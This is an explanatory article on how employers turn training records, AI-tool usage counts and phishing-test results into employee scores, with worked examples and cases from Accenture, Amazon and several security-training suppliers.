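# Workplace learning analytics used to score employees

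## What training systems record and how a record becomes a score

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about how people learn. In a workplace, the data comes from training that the employer provides or requires, such as a fire-safety course, a product quiz, an hour in a simulator, or a tutorial for a new AI assistant. Training departments use it for routine tasks, such as checking who still has to finish a course and which quiz questions employees often get wrong.

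Data from training systems can also feed people analytics, the use of data about staff to inform decisions on hiring, pay, promotion, retention or dismissal. Some employers announce this and design a measure for it. Others' managers may begin de facto scoring, for example by looking at a list of course completions before a promotion round and coming to use it as a rating of the people on it, although nobody adopted it as an appraisal. The usefulness of such a rating depends a good deal on what the software recorded.

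### What the systems hold

A learning management system (LMS) is software that employers use to assign and deliver courses and track who has done what. Many courses report to the LMS in a format called SCORM, and the *SCORM Run-Time Reference Guide* lists its fields. In version 1.2, a lesson has one of six statuses: passed, completed, failed, incomplete, browsed or not attempted. Other fields hold a score, the length of the current session and the total time across sessions. A course can also send each answer the learner gave, whether it was right, and the "latency", which is the time from when the question appears to the first response. An employer could therefore see that someone took four seconds to respond to a question about lifting heavy loads, but no field records whether the person knew the answer or guessed.

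A newer format, the Experience API or xAPI, also covers activity outside formal courses. Each record is a short statement with an actor, a verb and an object (such as a user ID, "completed" and the name of a video), stored in a database called a learning record store. The engineering association IEEE (2023) made xAPI a formal standard, and describes the store as a system for tracking data on experience, "especially in learning and human performance". A statement can also include a result. Miller's *Deep Dive*, a developer's guide to the format, gives the example of a 25-question quiz with 20 right answers, which has a raw score of 20 and a scaled score of 0.8. All the result fields are optional and the specification doesn't define how they relate to each other, so courses from two suppliers can produce records that look alike but mean different things.

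"Completed" can mean different things for different kinds of training. Skillsoft, which sells a corporate training platform, publishes a list of the statements its platform sends. The platform marks a video as completed once the viewer has watched a set percentage of it. A hosted file such as a PDF or a slide deck "typically completes on launch", so the employee only has to open it. For a link to an outside page, the administrator can let employees report completion themselves. If a customer's system cannot read the verb "scored", the platform can send "completed" after a benchmark test, which means only that the person submitted the test and received a score, whether high or low. The platform also logs arrivals at a page, and it may send several "experienced" statements during one sitting with an e-book, so the number of statements is a poor guide to how much someone read.

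HR software increasingly uses such records to assign or suggest skills. In Oracle's system, an administrator can set a course so that finishing it adds a skill, at a chosen level, to the person's profile. If opening a file counts as finishing, one click could add a skill. Workday suggests skills to employees based on their job profiles and completed projects, then adds suggestions from machine learning. Microsoft's *People Skills* is further removed from training, inferring skills from a person's role and work activity, including documents, emails, chats and meetings. Someone who writes a document on front-end development might get a tag for React or Angular, two web-programming tools, because those are the closest matches in the list. Microsoft warns that the inferences may be weaker for soft skills and for frontline staff, who spend little time in its software. The engine also ignores activity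 older than 90 days, so it would have little beyond a job title to use for an employee returning from four months' leave.

Engagement data is a looser category that covers records of how much a person uses a system or takes part, such as logins, clicks, time spent and survey answers. For example, the dashboard for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, compares adoption between groups of employees. Each group must have at least ten people by default, but administrators can lower the minimum to five. A separate export gives weekly figures for each user over six months, with identities removed. Microsoft withholds this export from managers whose access covers only their own team.

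### Why employers want the data

The Human Technology Institute (2026), an Australian research body that is otherwise critical of workplace surveillance, says it is widely accepted that employers will check whether workers are meeting their obligations. An employer may have to show a regulator or an insurer that staff took their safety training. It may also want to stop paying for unused software licences or find people who are stuck.

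Another reason to score employees from training records is distrust of managers' impressions. A manager's sense of who is keen to learn can depend on who sits nearby, who talks in meetings and whom the manager likes. A completion record at least applies the same rule to everyone, and a quiet employee at a remote site can cite it as evidence. *The dark sides of people analytics* (Giermindl, Strich and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 66 academic papers and found that 53 highlighted opportunities, often on the assumption that analytics is more objective and less error-prone than human judgement. The reviewers think this assumption can lead organisations to rely too heavily on the numbers.

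The evidence on whether monitoring improves performance is mixed. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports that companies using data analytics to monitor employee performance perform better than companies that do not, but have slightly lower well-being. Well-run companies may be more likely to buy analytics, so this is weak evidence that monitoring improves performance. A meta-analysis described by Scientific American found no correlation between the level of monitoring and employees' performance. Both findings can be true, since the first compares companies and the second concerns individual employees.

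Emily Zitek, who studies organisational behaviour at Cornell, told the trade publication Reworked that employees like these technologies when they can learn from them. They object when an evaluation seems to come "straight from the data" and they have no chance to add context. On that account, the shift from learning to evaluation matters more to employees than the data collection itself.

### Function creep, step by step

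Function creep is the use of data or a system for a purpose beyond its original one. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". Each change looks like a small extension of the existing use, but the system eventually does a different job, which people would have argued about if they had seen it coming. Ball (2021), in *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace*, a review of 398 articles for the European Commission's research centre, lists function creep among the risks that monitoring poses to employees' psychological and social well-being.

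Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that function creep shouldn't be treated as an exception, because designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. That seems largely right for training data, because a learning record store exists so that other software can query it. The objection doesn't undermine Koops's remedy, which is to check regularly what the system now does and make those responsible argue openly that a new use fits its purpose.

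The use of learning data changes in five steps: the employer collects it to support employees, displays it on a manager's dashboard, compares people with it, sets a threshold or ranking, and attaches a consequence. Hanna, an invented employee, can go through all five. She handles claims at an insurance company three days a week, and her colleague Piet does the same job five days a week.

In January the insurer puts 20 short modules on its LMS and tells staff that the records will help trainers see who needs support. This step is recognizable because the stated purpose is help and only the learner and the training staff can open an individual's record. Over four weeks Hanna completes 16 modules, averages 92% on the quizzes and logs in on nine days. A trainer notices the four missing modules and sends her a reminder. JPMorgan's 2026 pilot for junior bankers is somewhat similar. It compares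 the hours they report with activity on the bank's IT systems. According to People Managing People's *Coaching and Surveillance Come in the Same Tool*, which relays Financial Times reporting, the bankers get a weekly report with both numbers, and the bank says the tool is for awareness and won't be used in performance evaluation.

In March Hanna's team leader gets a dashboard. It uses no newly collected data, but it shows Hanna's name beside her figures on a screen that her line manager can open, which marks the display step. Ng and Poquet (2020), in *Exploratory study of analytics-based technologies used for corporate learning and development*, looked at 80 workplace tools and found that dashboards were the usual form of display and managers the most frequent audience. They judged that the tools offered "performative metrics" more than analytics that could support a learner's progress. The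 tools were a convenience sample, so the counts give only a rough picture of the market.

An employer or supplier can also undo this step. In 2020 Microsoft was testing Productivity Score, a tool for tracking how far an organisation had adopted its office software, and had added a feature that listed users by name with their actions over 28 days (Microsoft, 2020). After a week of criticism, it removed the names and kept the organisation's totals.

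The next step is to compare employees, using a sort button, a team average, or an arrow that marks each person as "above" or "below" their peers. Hanna's nine login days meant little to the trainer, but next to Piet's 16 they look like a lack of interest. The dashboard doesn't show that she worked only 12 days in the period. Three separate columns are awkward to sort, so someone in HR combines them into one score.

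The threshold step is the easiest to spot because a person's label changes at a set number. The threshold may appear as a pass mark, a traffic light or a "bottom 10%" list. The insurer colours every score under 75 amber, so Hanna's 73.1 is amber. Jane Bozarth, a training specialist, warns in OEB's *Learning Analytics and AI* (2024) that historical data taken out of context may mark someone as a low performer or as lacking management potential.

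In September Hanna applies for a senior post. Fourteen people have applied and HR is short of time, so it shortlists only those with a green score. Nobody at the insurer ever decided that logging in to a training site measures skill at handling claims. The shortlisting is the consequence. A record has reached this stage when it is used in a decision about the person, for example in a promotion file, a bonus sheet or a warning letter. A number is a score if removing it would change the decision, even if the company calls it something else.

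A supplier's disclaimer gives limited protection against this. Microsoft states that People Skills is "not designed for behavioral monitoring, performance management, or employment decisions", but the product lets managers see skills data on individual team members. In a product announcement, Microsoft also promotes a report that uses People Skills data as a way to support decisions on "talent management", which in many companies includes deciding whom to promote.

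### The arithmetic of a composite score

The insurer converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average, with weights of 40% for completed modules, 30% for quiz marks and 30% for login days. Hanna's score is 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 92 + 0.3 × 45 = 73.1, and Piet's is 82.2.

| | Hanna | Piet |
|---|---|---|
| Modules completed, out of 20 | 16 (80) | 18 (90) |
| Average quiz mark | 92 | 74 |
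| Days logged in, out of 20 | 9 (45) | 16 (80) |
| Score with weights 40/30/30 | 73.1 | 82.2 |
| Score with weights 40/50/10 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

Suppose HR moves 20 percentage points of weight from logins to quizzes. Hanna is now ahead and both employees are green, though neither has done anything differently. With the weight of completions fixed at 40%, Hanna moves ahead once quiz marks count for more than about 47%. Equal weights are also a choice, so they have the same problem. Microsoft's Productivity Score added up eight categories of 100 points each, so an organisation's network connectivity counted for as much as its teamwork.

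Hidden decisions other than the weights also affect the score. If the insurer divided Hanna's nine login days by the 12 days she actually worked, her login figure would be 75 and her original score would rise to 82.1, a tenth of a point behind Piet's. If her four missing modules are PDF files that the system marks complete when opened, she could open and close them all in under a minute without reading a word, which would raise her score from 73.1 to 81.1 and change her rating to green.

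This last move is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops working well when it is used as a target. The trainer could get some idea of who had looked at the material from the completions when nothing depended on them, but once they are used to make a shortlist, they also reflect who has worked out the rule. Bozarth makes the same point about quiz scores, which are only proxies for learning.

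The distortion also affects work that the score leaves out. *The case against performance metrics* (McNamara, 2026) reports a University of Queensland study of 283 employees in the United Kingdom, in which intense monitoring was associated with neglect of untracked tasks. At the insurer, an hour spent helping a new colleague with a difficult claim earns no points.

### A licence, a test and a by-product

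Arguments about training data often go wrong because people use one word, "record", for three different things.

When a job requires a qualification, a training record can properly decide who may do it. In the United States, for instance, an employer must certify that each forklift operator has been trained and has passed an evaluation, and a person without that record may not drive. Only passing matters, so a driver who passed with 98% is no more entitled to drive than one who passed with 81%.

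A selection test is different because it is designed to compare people. When this is done properly, the designers first analyze the job, then give every candidate the same tasks under the same conditions and tell them what is at stake. They also check the test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores forecast later performance, usually expressed as a correlation between 0 and 1.

The software recorded Hanna's login days as a by-product. Nobody told her they would count, and nobody checked whether they have any connection with handling claims, though they might. An employer could reasonably suspect that people who finish optional courses are more conscientious, and could test the idea against later results. If it held up, and staff knew about it, the record would be on its way to becoming a proper selection measure. Without that work, a score based on the record is a guess, even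 if it is calculated to a decimal place.

A single course can produce more than one kind of record. Passing the forklift refresher is a qualification, and an employer has good reason to stop a driver whose certificate has lapsed from operating a forklift. The same LMS also records the number of attempts, the minutes spent and the completion date, but these are by-products of the course, and an employer needs a separate justification for ranking drivers by them.

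### The legal vocabulary

Purpose limitation is the rule in data-protection law that comes closest to a ban on function creep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes, and the data may not be "further processed in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Hanna's employer collected her records to help trainers, so it would have to argue that shortlisting is compatible with that purpose. Kornweitz points out that what counts as incompatible is often unclear. The British regulator's guidance on monitoring workers is more concrete. According to *Watching employers watching their workers*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, an employer may change the purpose only if the new one is compatible with the old, if it obtains consent, or if it has a clear obligation or function set out in law.

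The GDPR defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and gives performance at work as an example. Hanna's composite score fits this definition even if a human draws up the shortlist, but her team leader's private opinion of her does not. The EU's AI Act has separate categories for AI systems that rate people, including high-risk systems and social scoring.

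A works council is a body elected by employees, with legal rights to information, consultation or consent on workplace matters. Its strongest right is co-determination, which lets it block a measure until it agrees or an arbitration body decides. Microsoft tells administrators to consider works-council guidelines when they configure People Skills. A council that approved a training platform in January may not know about the amber label that kept Hanna off the shortlist in September.

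## AI-tool logins and course records in promotion decisions

In February 2026 Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 employees, started counting how often some of its senior staff logged in to its AI tools, and told them that using the tools would matter for promotion. Unlike Hanna's insurer, where nobody ever decided to rate claims handlers by their logins, Accenture chose to do this and announced it months before the promotion round, so its staff at least knew what would count. However, logins may not be good evidence of the skill the firm wants.

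### Accenture's weekly logins

The policy became public through a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times carried as *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Accenture had told senior managers and associate directors that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. That month it began collecting data on some senior employees' individual weekly logins to its AI tools. These included AI Refinery, which Accenture offers to companies for turning AI technology into business applications, and SynOps, which combines data, AI and staff to change how clients run their operations.

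It is less clear how much the logins counted. In an internal email, Accenture called use of the tools "a visible input to talent discussions" about that summer's promotions. A panel could weigh an input against a candidate's clients and revenue, so a senior manager with superb client results and few logins could still be promoted, whereas a requirement could rule that manager out. The published wording also gives no number of logins for regular adoption, so it is unclear whether once a week is enough.

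Accenture already had course records for roughly 70% of its workforce, or 550,000 of about 780,000 people, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*. A course record does little to separate candidates when so many people have one, and it doesn't show that anyone used the training afterwards. Logins at least come from after the course. Three executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times that senior managers and partners had been harder to win over than junior staff, which helps explain the focus on senior people.

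The policy did not apply to staff in 12 European countries, to the division that handles US federal contracts, or to certain joint ventures. The press reports give no reason. European employees' consultation rights may explain the first exemption, and federal clients and joint-venture partners may have their own rules about software, but these are guesses. The exemptions also complicate promotion rounds that compare candidates across countries. A panel might have a login figure for a candidate in Chicago and a blank for one in an exempt country, and someone would have to tell the panel that the blank doesn't mean zero logins.

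Accenture staff had reason to fear losing their jobs as well as missing a promotion. In September 2025 the company announced a six-month programme with charges of up to $865 million, Fortune (2025) reported. It planned to retrain staff first, and then turn to "exiting people" where retraining would not work. Chief executive Julie Sweet told investors that, "based on our experience", reskilling was "not a viable path for the skills we need" for some people. The charges are a poor guide to how many people were affected, because they also covered assets that had lost value. The Free Press Journal's *Accenture Announces Over 11,000 Job Cuts Amid AI-Driven Restructuring* breaks down one quarter's $615 million into $344 million for severance and $271 million for those assets. Total charges later reached $923 million, according to Fortune (2026), although Accenture expected its overall headcount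 to grow.

Accenture cannot have used the login data to decide the first of these exits, because it began collecting the data about five months after Sweet spoke. It is unclear what the firm used instead. "Experience" could cover anything from failed courses to a manager's hunch. An employee whom the firm judges impossible to retrain would have far more at stake than a candidate for promotion.

Two people inside Accenture told the Financial Times that some of the AI tools were "broken slop generators". One of them, whom the policy did not affect, said they would "quit immediately" if it did. If they are right about the tools, a senior manager who tries one, finds it poor and returns to an older method will have a lower login count despite having shown good judgement.

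By October the firm was also trying to limit its spending on AI. *Accenture Just Capped Employees' Claude Spending at $29 a Month* (Ehsan, 2026) describes an internal memo on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. From 1 October Accenture centrally pays only $29 a month per person, and a project or team budget must cover anything above that. One consultant who was building an AI system for several clients had been using $500 to $1,000 a month. The February report did not name Claude among the tracked tools, so the cap may not affect promotion data. But it makes usage depend partly on who will pay, and two equally skilled consultants could have very different totals because one works on a project with a generous budget.

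### Amazon's token leaderboard

The clearest example so far of staff inflating a usage count comes from Amazon. A group of employees there built Kirorank, a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. People climbed it by using more tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and suppliers bill for. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), employees across the company could open the leaderboard, and heavy use earned internal badges. Separately, Amazon officially aimed for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week.

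Some staff responded by inventing work. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* relays accounts of employees who increased their token use with MeshClaw, an in-house platform for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents can deploy code, sort email and work in the chat program Slack. Tech workers call this padding "tokenmaxxing".

A single needless task can change a ranking based on token use. In an invented example, two engineers, Ana and Ben, use 10 million and 4 million tokens a week on real tasks, so Ana ranks higher. If both use AI sensibly, that order may be informative. Ben then sets an agent to summarise the same folder every night, using a million tokens each time. After a week he has used 11 million tokens and ranks above Ana. This is another case of Goodhart's law, but here the employer also has to pay for 7 million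 tokens that nobody needed.

Amazon said that usage statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed that managers looked at them anyway. One told 404 Media about cheating on the leaderboard after managers complained of too little AI use. Tech Newsday reports that the complaint came in a performance review. The employee automated prompts unrelated to the job and called it "the most fun I've had at work". This is a single anonymous account, and Amazon denies tracking usage as a performance metric. If the account is accurate, AI use was being scored in practice, and the employee changed their behaviour because of it.

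Amazon closed the Kirorank leaderboard on 29 May 2026. It said in an internal announcement that the goal had been met because AI use had become widespread. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the tool had begun with "good intentions" but had pushed up costs, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", he asked them. Amazon also told the press that the leaderboard was a beta version and not an approved tool. Many of the comments under the internal announcement asked for the leaderboard back. All of Amazon's reasons can be true, but cost best explains why it would shut down a popular leaderboard it could have left running.

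The company now also uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. It is harder to inflate than a token total because the code must be useful, though someone has to decide what counts as useful.

However, Amazon has not abandoned usage counts for individuals. In June it told Fortune (2026) that it measures tokens to understand cost and efficiency and discourages their use as a measure of developers' productivity. In October it published a memo to its engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In the memo, engineering leaders call token counts and adoption figures "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters", but also report that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". They consider it appropriate for engineers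 to use the figures, with care, when thinking about their careers. As Tilo (2026) points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, the memo leaves out whether the figures enter formal reviews or promotion decisions, so engineers who want to be promoted have reason not to ignore them.

The correlation deserves some weight, since Amazon has thousands of developers and can see what they produce. But the memo doesn't quantify it, and its only explanation is that the keenest teams deliver more while those who don't adopt AI fall behind. Strong teams may simply take up new tools sooner, in which case heavy use would be a sign of a good team without being the cause. A correlation across teams also may not hold between two engineers on the same team. The figures may become less reliable now that Amazon has told engineers to consider them when thinking about their careers.

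### Counting use and judging results

Other employers added AI to reviews in the same two years, but they ask managers to look at different things. KPMG, another large consulting and accounting firm, is closest to Accenture. It already tracked how staff used tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, and Burleigh reports that managers assess AI use in annual reviews from the 2026 cycle onwards, though they assess it against goals. Niale Cleobury, who leads the firm's work on AI and its workforce, described a question about what each person will do to bring AI into their work. An employee could meet such a goal with two or three well-chosen uses over the year. But a busy manager could judge employees by their usage figures instead, and then KPMG's system would work much like Accenture's.

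Since 2025, anyone applying for promotion at Ring, Amazon's home-security business, has had to explain how they use AI in their job. Managers must also show how it helps them do "more with less" without adding staff. A written explanation favours people who write well about themselves, but a reviewer can ask to see the work and check the explanation against it, which isn't possible with a login count.

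Meta made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation for 2026, so employees have to show that AI improved their results or that they built tools that helped others. An employee also built a usage ranking, "Claudeonomics", which management had not ordered. According to Munis (2026), it listed the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) puts total use at over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per employee. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was not in the top 250, which suggests that the ranking was at best a partial guide to an employee's importance. The leaderboard was taken down after the press reported on it.

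Tim Seamans, vice-president of AI acceleration at the cybersecurity company Mimecast, told Stoller (2026) that the official rule is to credit employees in reviews only for the value they create, not for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them (*Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*). About half of employees have set "AI growth goals", such as earning a certificate in AI fluency, so a course record can enter a review as a goal the employee chose.

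Mimecast nevertheless has AI agents compile regular reports for managers on each employee's AI use and token efficiency. A manager who has just read that someone is near the bottom of the team has to set this aside when judging value, and few people can do that reliably. Employees with higher certificates also get larger token allowances, so part of any gap in use between two colleagues may come from the allowance.

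It is unclear how common these practices are. HiBob, which sells HR software, polled 1,200 people who make decisions about AI in companies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 67% of their organisations link AI proficiency to promotions, 50% to performance ratings and 28% to pay. These shares are probably too high for employers in general, because people in charge of AI tend to work where AI matters, they may report plans as existing practice, and HiBob benefits if employers believe the practice is widespread. "Proficiency" could also include Ring's written explanation, a certificate or a weekly login. The survey suggests that many companies interested in AI say they consider AI proficiency in promotions, but it doesn't show how many count logins.

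### The employers' case, and what a login can show

The employers have some support from Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, who told Roytburg that "humans are rigid in how they do things" and that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Luria also thought the padding at Amazon unhealthy and predictable, because people who are told they will succeed by using a resource more will use it more. Accenture has a commercial reason as well, since it sells advice on AI to thousands of companies and a leader who has never worked with the technology is badly placed to give it. Using AI is part of that job much as reading accounts is part of an auditor's, and a firm may reasonably refuse to promote someone who can't do it.

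Employers also have a decent reason to count use even though results are what matter. Amazon's engineering leaders would prefer to measure long-term outcomes, but these arrive late and are hard to separate from everything else that affects a business, while login data is available the same week. Managers may also lack the knowledge to judge AI work themselves. In HiBob's survey, only 36% of respondents thought their direct managers were highly prepared to build their teams' AI skills.

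Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, goes further and defends heavy use itself. He says his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. But Bosworth already knew this engineer's output when he looked at the tokens. A promotion panel that starts from the tokens has to infer output from them, and it will find people like Ben as well as excellent engineers.

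A login is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone opened a session in a tool during a given week. In an invented example covering 20 weeks, a senior manager named Ruth opens SynOps every Monday, glances at it and closes it, which gives her 20 active weeks. Omar, another senior manager, spends three weeks using AI Refinery to build a forecasting system for a client, then hands it over and moves to a project that doesn't need the tool, which gives him three. If the panel wants people who can advise clients on AI, Omar is the better candidate, but ranking by active weeks would put Ruth well ahead of him.

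Login counts are more informative when they are zero. An employee with no logins in six months has not used that tool, and the employer can reasonably ask why. They might have used a different AI product, lacked a licence, or worked on something the tool can't help with. But zeros become rare once the firm announces that logins count towards promotion, because anyone can avoid one by spending ten seconds a week logging in. Those who still have a zero may be refusing on principle, on leave or unaware of the rule, and people who dislike AI but want promotion will look like everyone else in the records.

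Accenture would find such padding harder to detect than Amazon did. Amazon had to pay for the computing capacity its inflated token use consumed, and the expense eventually led someone to question it. An empty login costs almost nothing, so a firm could rely on a worthless measure for several promotion rounds without any sign of it in its accounts.

Usage counts also leave out the extra work that one person's AI use can create for others. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, had told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Lütke complained that some were now producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. The sender's usage count rises, but it doesn't include the hour a colleague spends repairing the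 code. Caitlin Collins of Betterworks, quoted in Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), argues that HR teams who track only whether staff use AI are collecting the wrong data. Betterworks sells performance-management software, so it has an interest in employers collecting something else, but Amazon's experience supports Collins on this point.

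Amazon's October memo describes a better use for the same numbers. It advises managers to find out why the lowest tenth of AI users use it so little, and to check whether the output of the highest tenth has risen to match their use. It says engineers whose work does not benefit from current tools should document the reason and take it to their manager, and calls this "a finding, not a failing". Managers can then use the count to decide whom to talk to, and employees can supply the context that the software didn't record. This works only if employees believe they can answer honestly. An engineer who suspects that the same figure will be used in promotion decisions has a good reason to raise it by running an agent overnight and so avoid the conversation.

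## Phishing tests and individual security risk scores

Many employers test their staff with harmless imitations of phishing emails, which seem to come from a trusted sender and try to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. The employers log who clicks and show those people a short lesson. These tests count employees' mistakes, whereas Accenture and Amazon counted how often employees did something the company wanted. Some employers also combine the clicks with course records into a risk score for each employee.

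In 2023 IBM identified phishing as the largest single source of successful breaches, at 16% (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). The US health department recommends monthly phishing simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations. Neither the breach figure nor the recommendation shows whether simulation results can fairly be used to rate a particular employee.

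### How a click becomes a score

Suppliers of security training usually calculate the scores, and some publish their method. According to MetaCompliance's *How are risk scores calculated?*, engagement with assigned content makes up 34% of the score, quizzes 33% and phishing simulations 33%. The score rises if an employee leaves a course unfinished or needs several attempts to pass a quiz. Optional courses count if the employer has switched on scoring for them. In the phishing simulations, clicking a link, entering data and opening an attachment add 11 points each, while reporting a fake email lowers the score. A score under 40 means low risk, and one over 80 means high risk.

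Two thirds of this security score therefore come from training records. If the parts simply add up, an employee who fell for every kind of trick in the phishing tests, but finished all the courses and passed each quiz first time, would have 33 points and a low-risk label. A colleague who never interacted with a fake email, but fell behind on courses and struggled with the quizzes, could have 67 points and a medium-risk label, even though the first employee would be a much easier target for an attacker.

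KnowBe4, another supplier, calculates a score between 10 and 90 from seven areas of behaviour and labels anyone at 54 or above "Critical". Some factors that raise the score are outside the employee's control. If the employer has no product that monitors a given area, such as laptop security, KnowBe4 uses a default value that assumes some risk. New users start with an increase that lasts up to 90 days unless they do something secure in the area concerned. If the employer trains people on its own LMS and doesn't send KnowBe4 the records, staff appear untrained and their scores go up.

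These defaults make some sense for a company looking for its own weak spots, since an unmonitored laptop is a risk, but they are a poor way to judge the person using it. KnowBe4 doesn't let customers change the weights, which stops a company from making itself look safer than it is. However, its risk reports give no direct access to the raw data, so an employee with a score of 55 would find it hard to check the calculation. Neither KnowBe4's explanation of its score nor MetaCompliance's covers predictive validity, such as how well the score forecasts who will fall for a real attack.

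Other suppliers also combine training records with phishing results. In Mimecast's *Human Risk Scorecards*, late training counts as bad behaviour, like clicking on a phishing link. PhishingBox gives training and phishing results equal weight, but it tells customers that the score should reflect patterns over time rather than an isolated failure.

### Warnings, lost access and dismissal

The clearest written penalties come from American state and local governments, which often publish their policies. Woodbury County's *Security Awareness* (2023), which applies to everyone who uses the Iowa county's network, sets out a response to each failure within a rolling 12-month period. North Dakota's IT department (NDIT) has a similar series of escalating responses for state agencies.

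| Failures in 12 months | Woodbury County | North Dakota |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refresher course within 7 days | Page on the signs of a fake email |
| 2 | Remedial course within 5 days; notice to supervisor | Same page |
| 3 | Same as for 2 | Additional training |
| 4 | Notice to HR; no network access until the person repeats the initial training | Session with NDIT; notice to supervisor |
| 5 or more | No network access pending disciplinary action | NDIT contacts HR |

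Woodbury County also counts real phishing emails if the employee's response could have harmed the network. North Dakota reports employees to HR for leaving a course unfinished for 60 days, even if they have never clicked on a phishing email.

Oklahoma goes further. Under its *Simulated Phishing Campaign Standard*, last revised in September 2025, repeated failures may lead to loss of access, referral to HR and "potential termination". The standard doesn't specify how many failures count as "repeated", so with one test a quarter it could mean two in a year. Replying to the fake email or forwarding it also counts as a failure, so an employee who forwards it to a colleague to ask whether it's genuine has failed, although asking is sensible. The state wants employees to click the reporting button instead.

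The credit bureau Equifax sends every employee a monthly security scorecard and includes a security measure in every eligible employee's annual bonus calculation. Jamil Farshchi, then its security chief, said in SC Media's *CISOs score big on employee risk* (2020) that the company was applying its skill in credit scoring to its own staff. According to its *2025 Security Annual Report*, Equifax ran more than 240,000 phishing simulations that year, about 11 for each employee and contractor, and made them harder. Equifax does not specify in its public descriptions whether clicks on these emails affect the bonus.

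Evidence of actual dismissals is thinner. The journalist behind Krebs on Security (2019) met someone at a conference whose employer had reportedly dismissed people for repeated clicks, the first such case the journalist had heard of. In IT Brew's *How to address the repeat phishing simulation offender* (2024), security expert Crumbaugh claims to know of several Fortune 50 companies that dismiss people after three failed tests, but names none of them. Milder penalties are common. In a survey of security-awareness professionals, the British research centre CREST found that over 90% of organisations use some kind of sanction, which can be as light as retaking an online course. CREST's *Phishing your staff* reports that 42% had issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches, a category that covers more than failed tests.

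### Does the training work?

Employers usually present phishing tests as training, but the best evidence suggests that this training does very little. An employee who keeps clicking may therefore not have had a fair chance to improve.

Ho and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month, using ten different emails in all. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got a lesson, either a static page or an interactive exercise, in a general version or one adapted to the email they had just fallen for. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

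The choice of email had a much larger effect on click rates. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

The effect was probably small partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests, though people who finish may be more careful to begin with. The annual security course made no detectable difference. Staff who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date. Risk scores that reward course completion therefore improved a person's record for something that did not make them measurably less likely to click.

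An earlier trial had even less encouraging results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which each received eight fake emails. Half the employees were shown a voluntary training page if they fell for one. They clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The researchers suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the IT department was protecting them.

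In the same trial, a short warning banner did reduce clicks. A third of the employees received the fake emails with no warning and clicked 3,964 times. Another third saw a banner saying that the email looked suspicious and clicked 1,427 times, almost two thirds less. More detailed warnings did not do significantly better. The IT department decides whether employees see such a banner.

Members of the same team returned to the question in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024). According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training brought a small improvement this time, but people who only received emails warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. This gives some support to employers who believe in deterrence, but it also fits the simpler explanation Ho and colleagues favour, that people benefit from any reminder that phishing exists.

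### Three clicks by luck

Even a well-run programme of tests will produce repeat clickers by chance. Suppose a firm sends each of its 10,000 employees ten tests a year, and every employee has the same 10% chance of clicking on each test. The chance of no clicks is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%. The chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 38.7%, and of two is 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸, or 19.4%. That leaves 7.0%, or about 700 people, who click three times or more.

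Under a three-strikes rule, the firm would dismiss all 700, though none of them is more careless than the colleagues who stay. If it kept them and repeated the exercise the next year, it would get another list of about 700, and only about 49 people would be on both lists.

The first list would also look convincing, because its 7% of employees would account for 23% of all clicks purely by luck. IANS Research's *How to Deal with Individuals Who Repeatedly Fail Phishing Simulations* (2022) cites a study of 6,000 users in which 6% were responsible for more than 29% of failures. A good part of such a concentration can appear even when employees don't differ at all, so it doesn't by itself show that there is a small group of problem employees.

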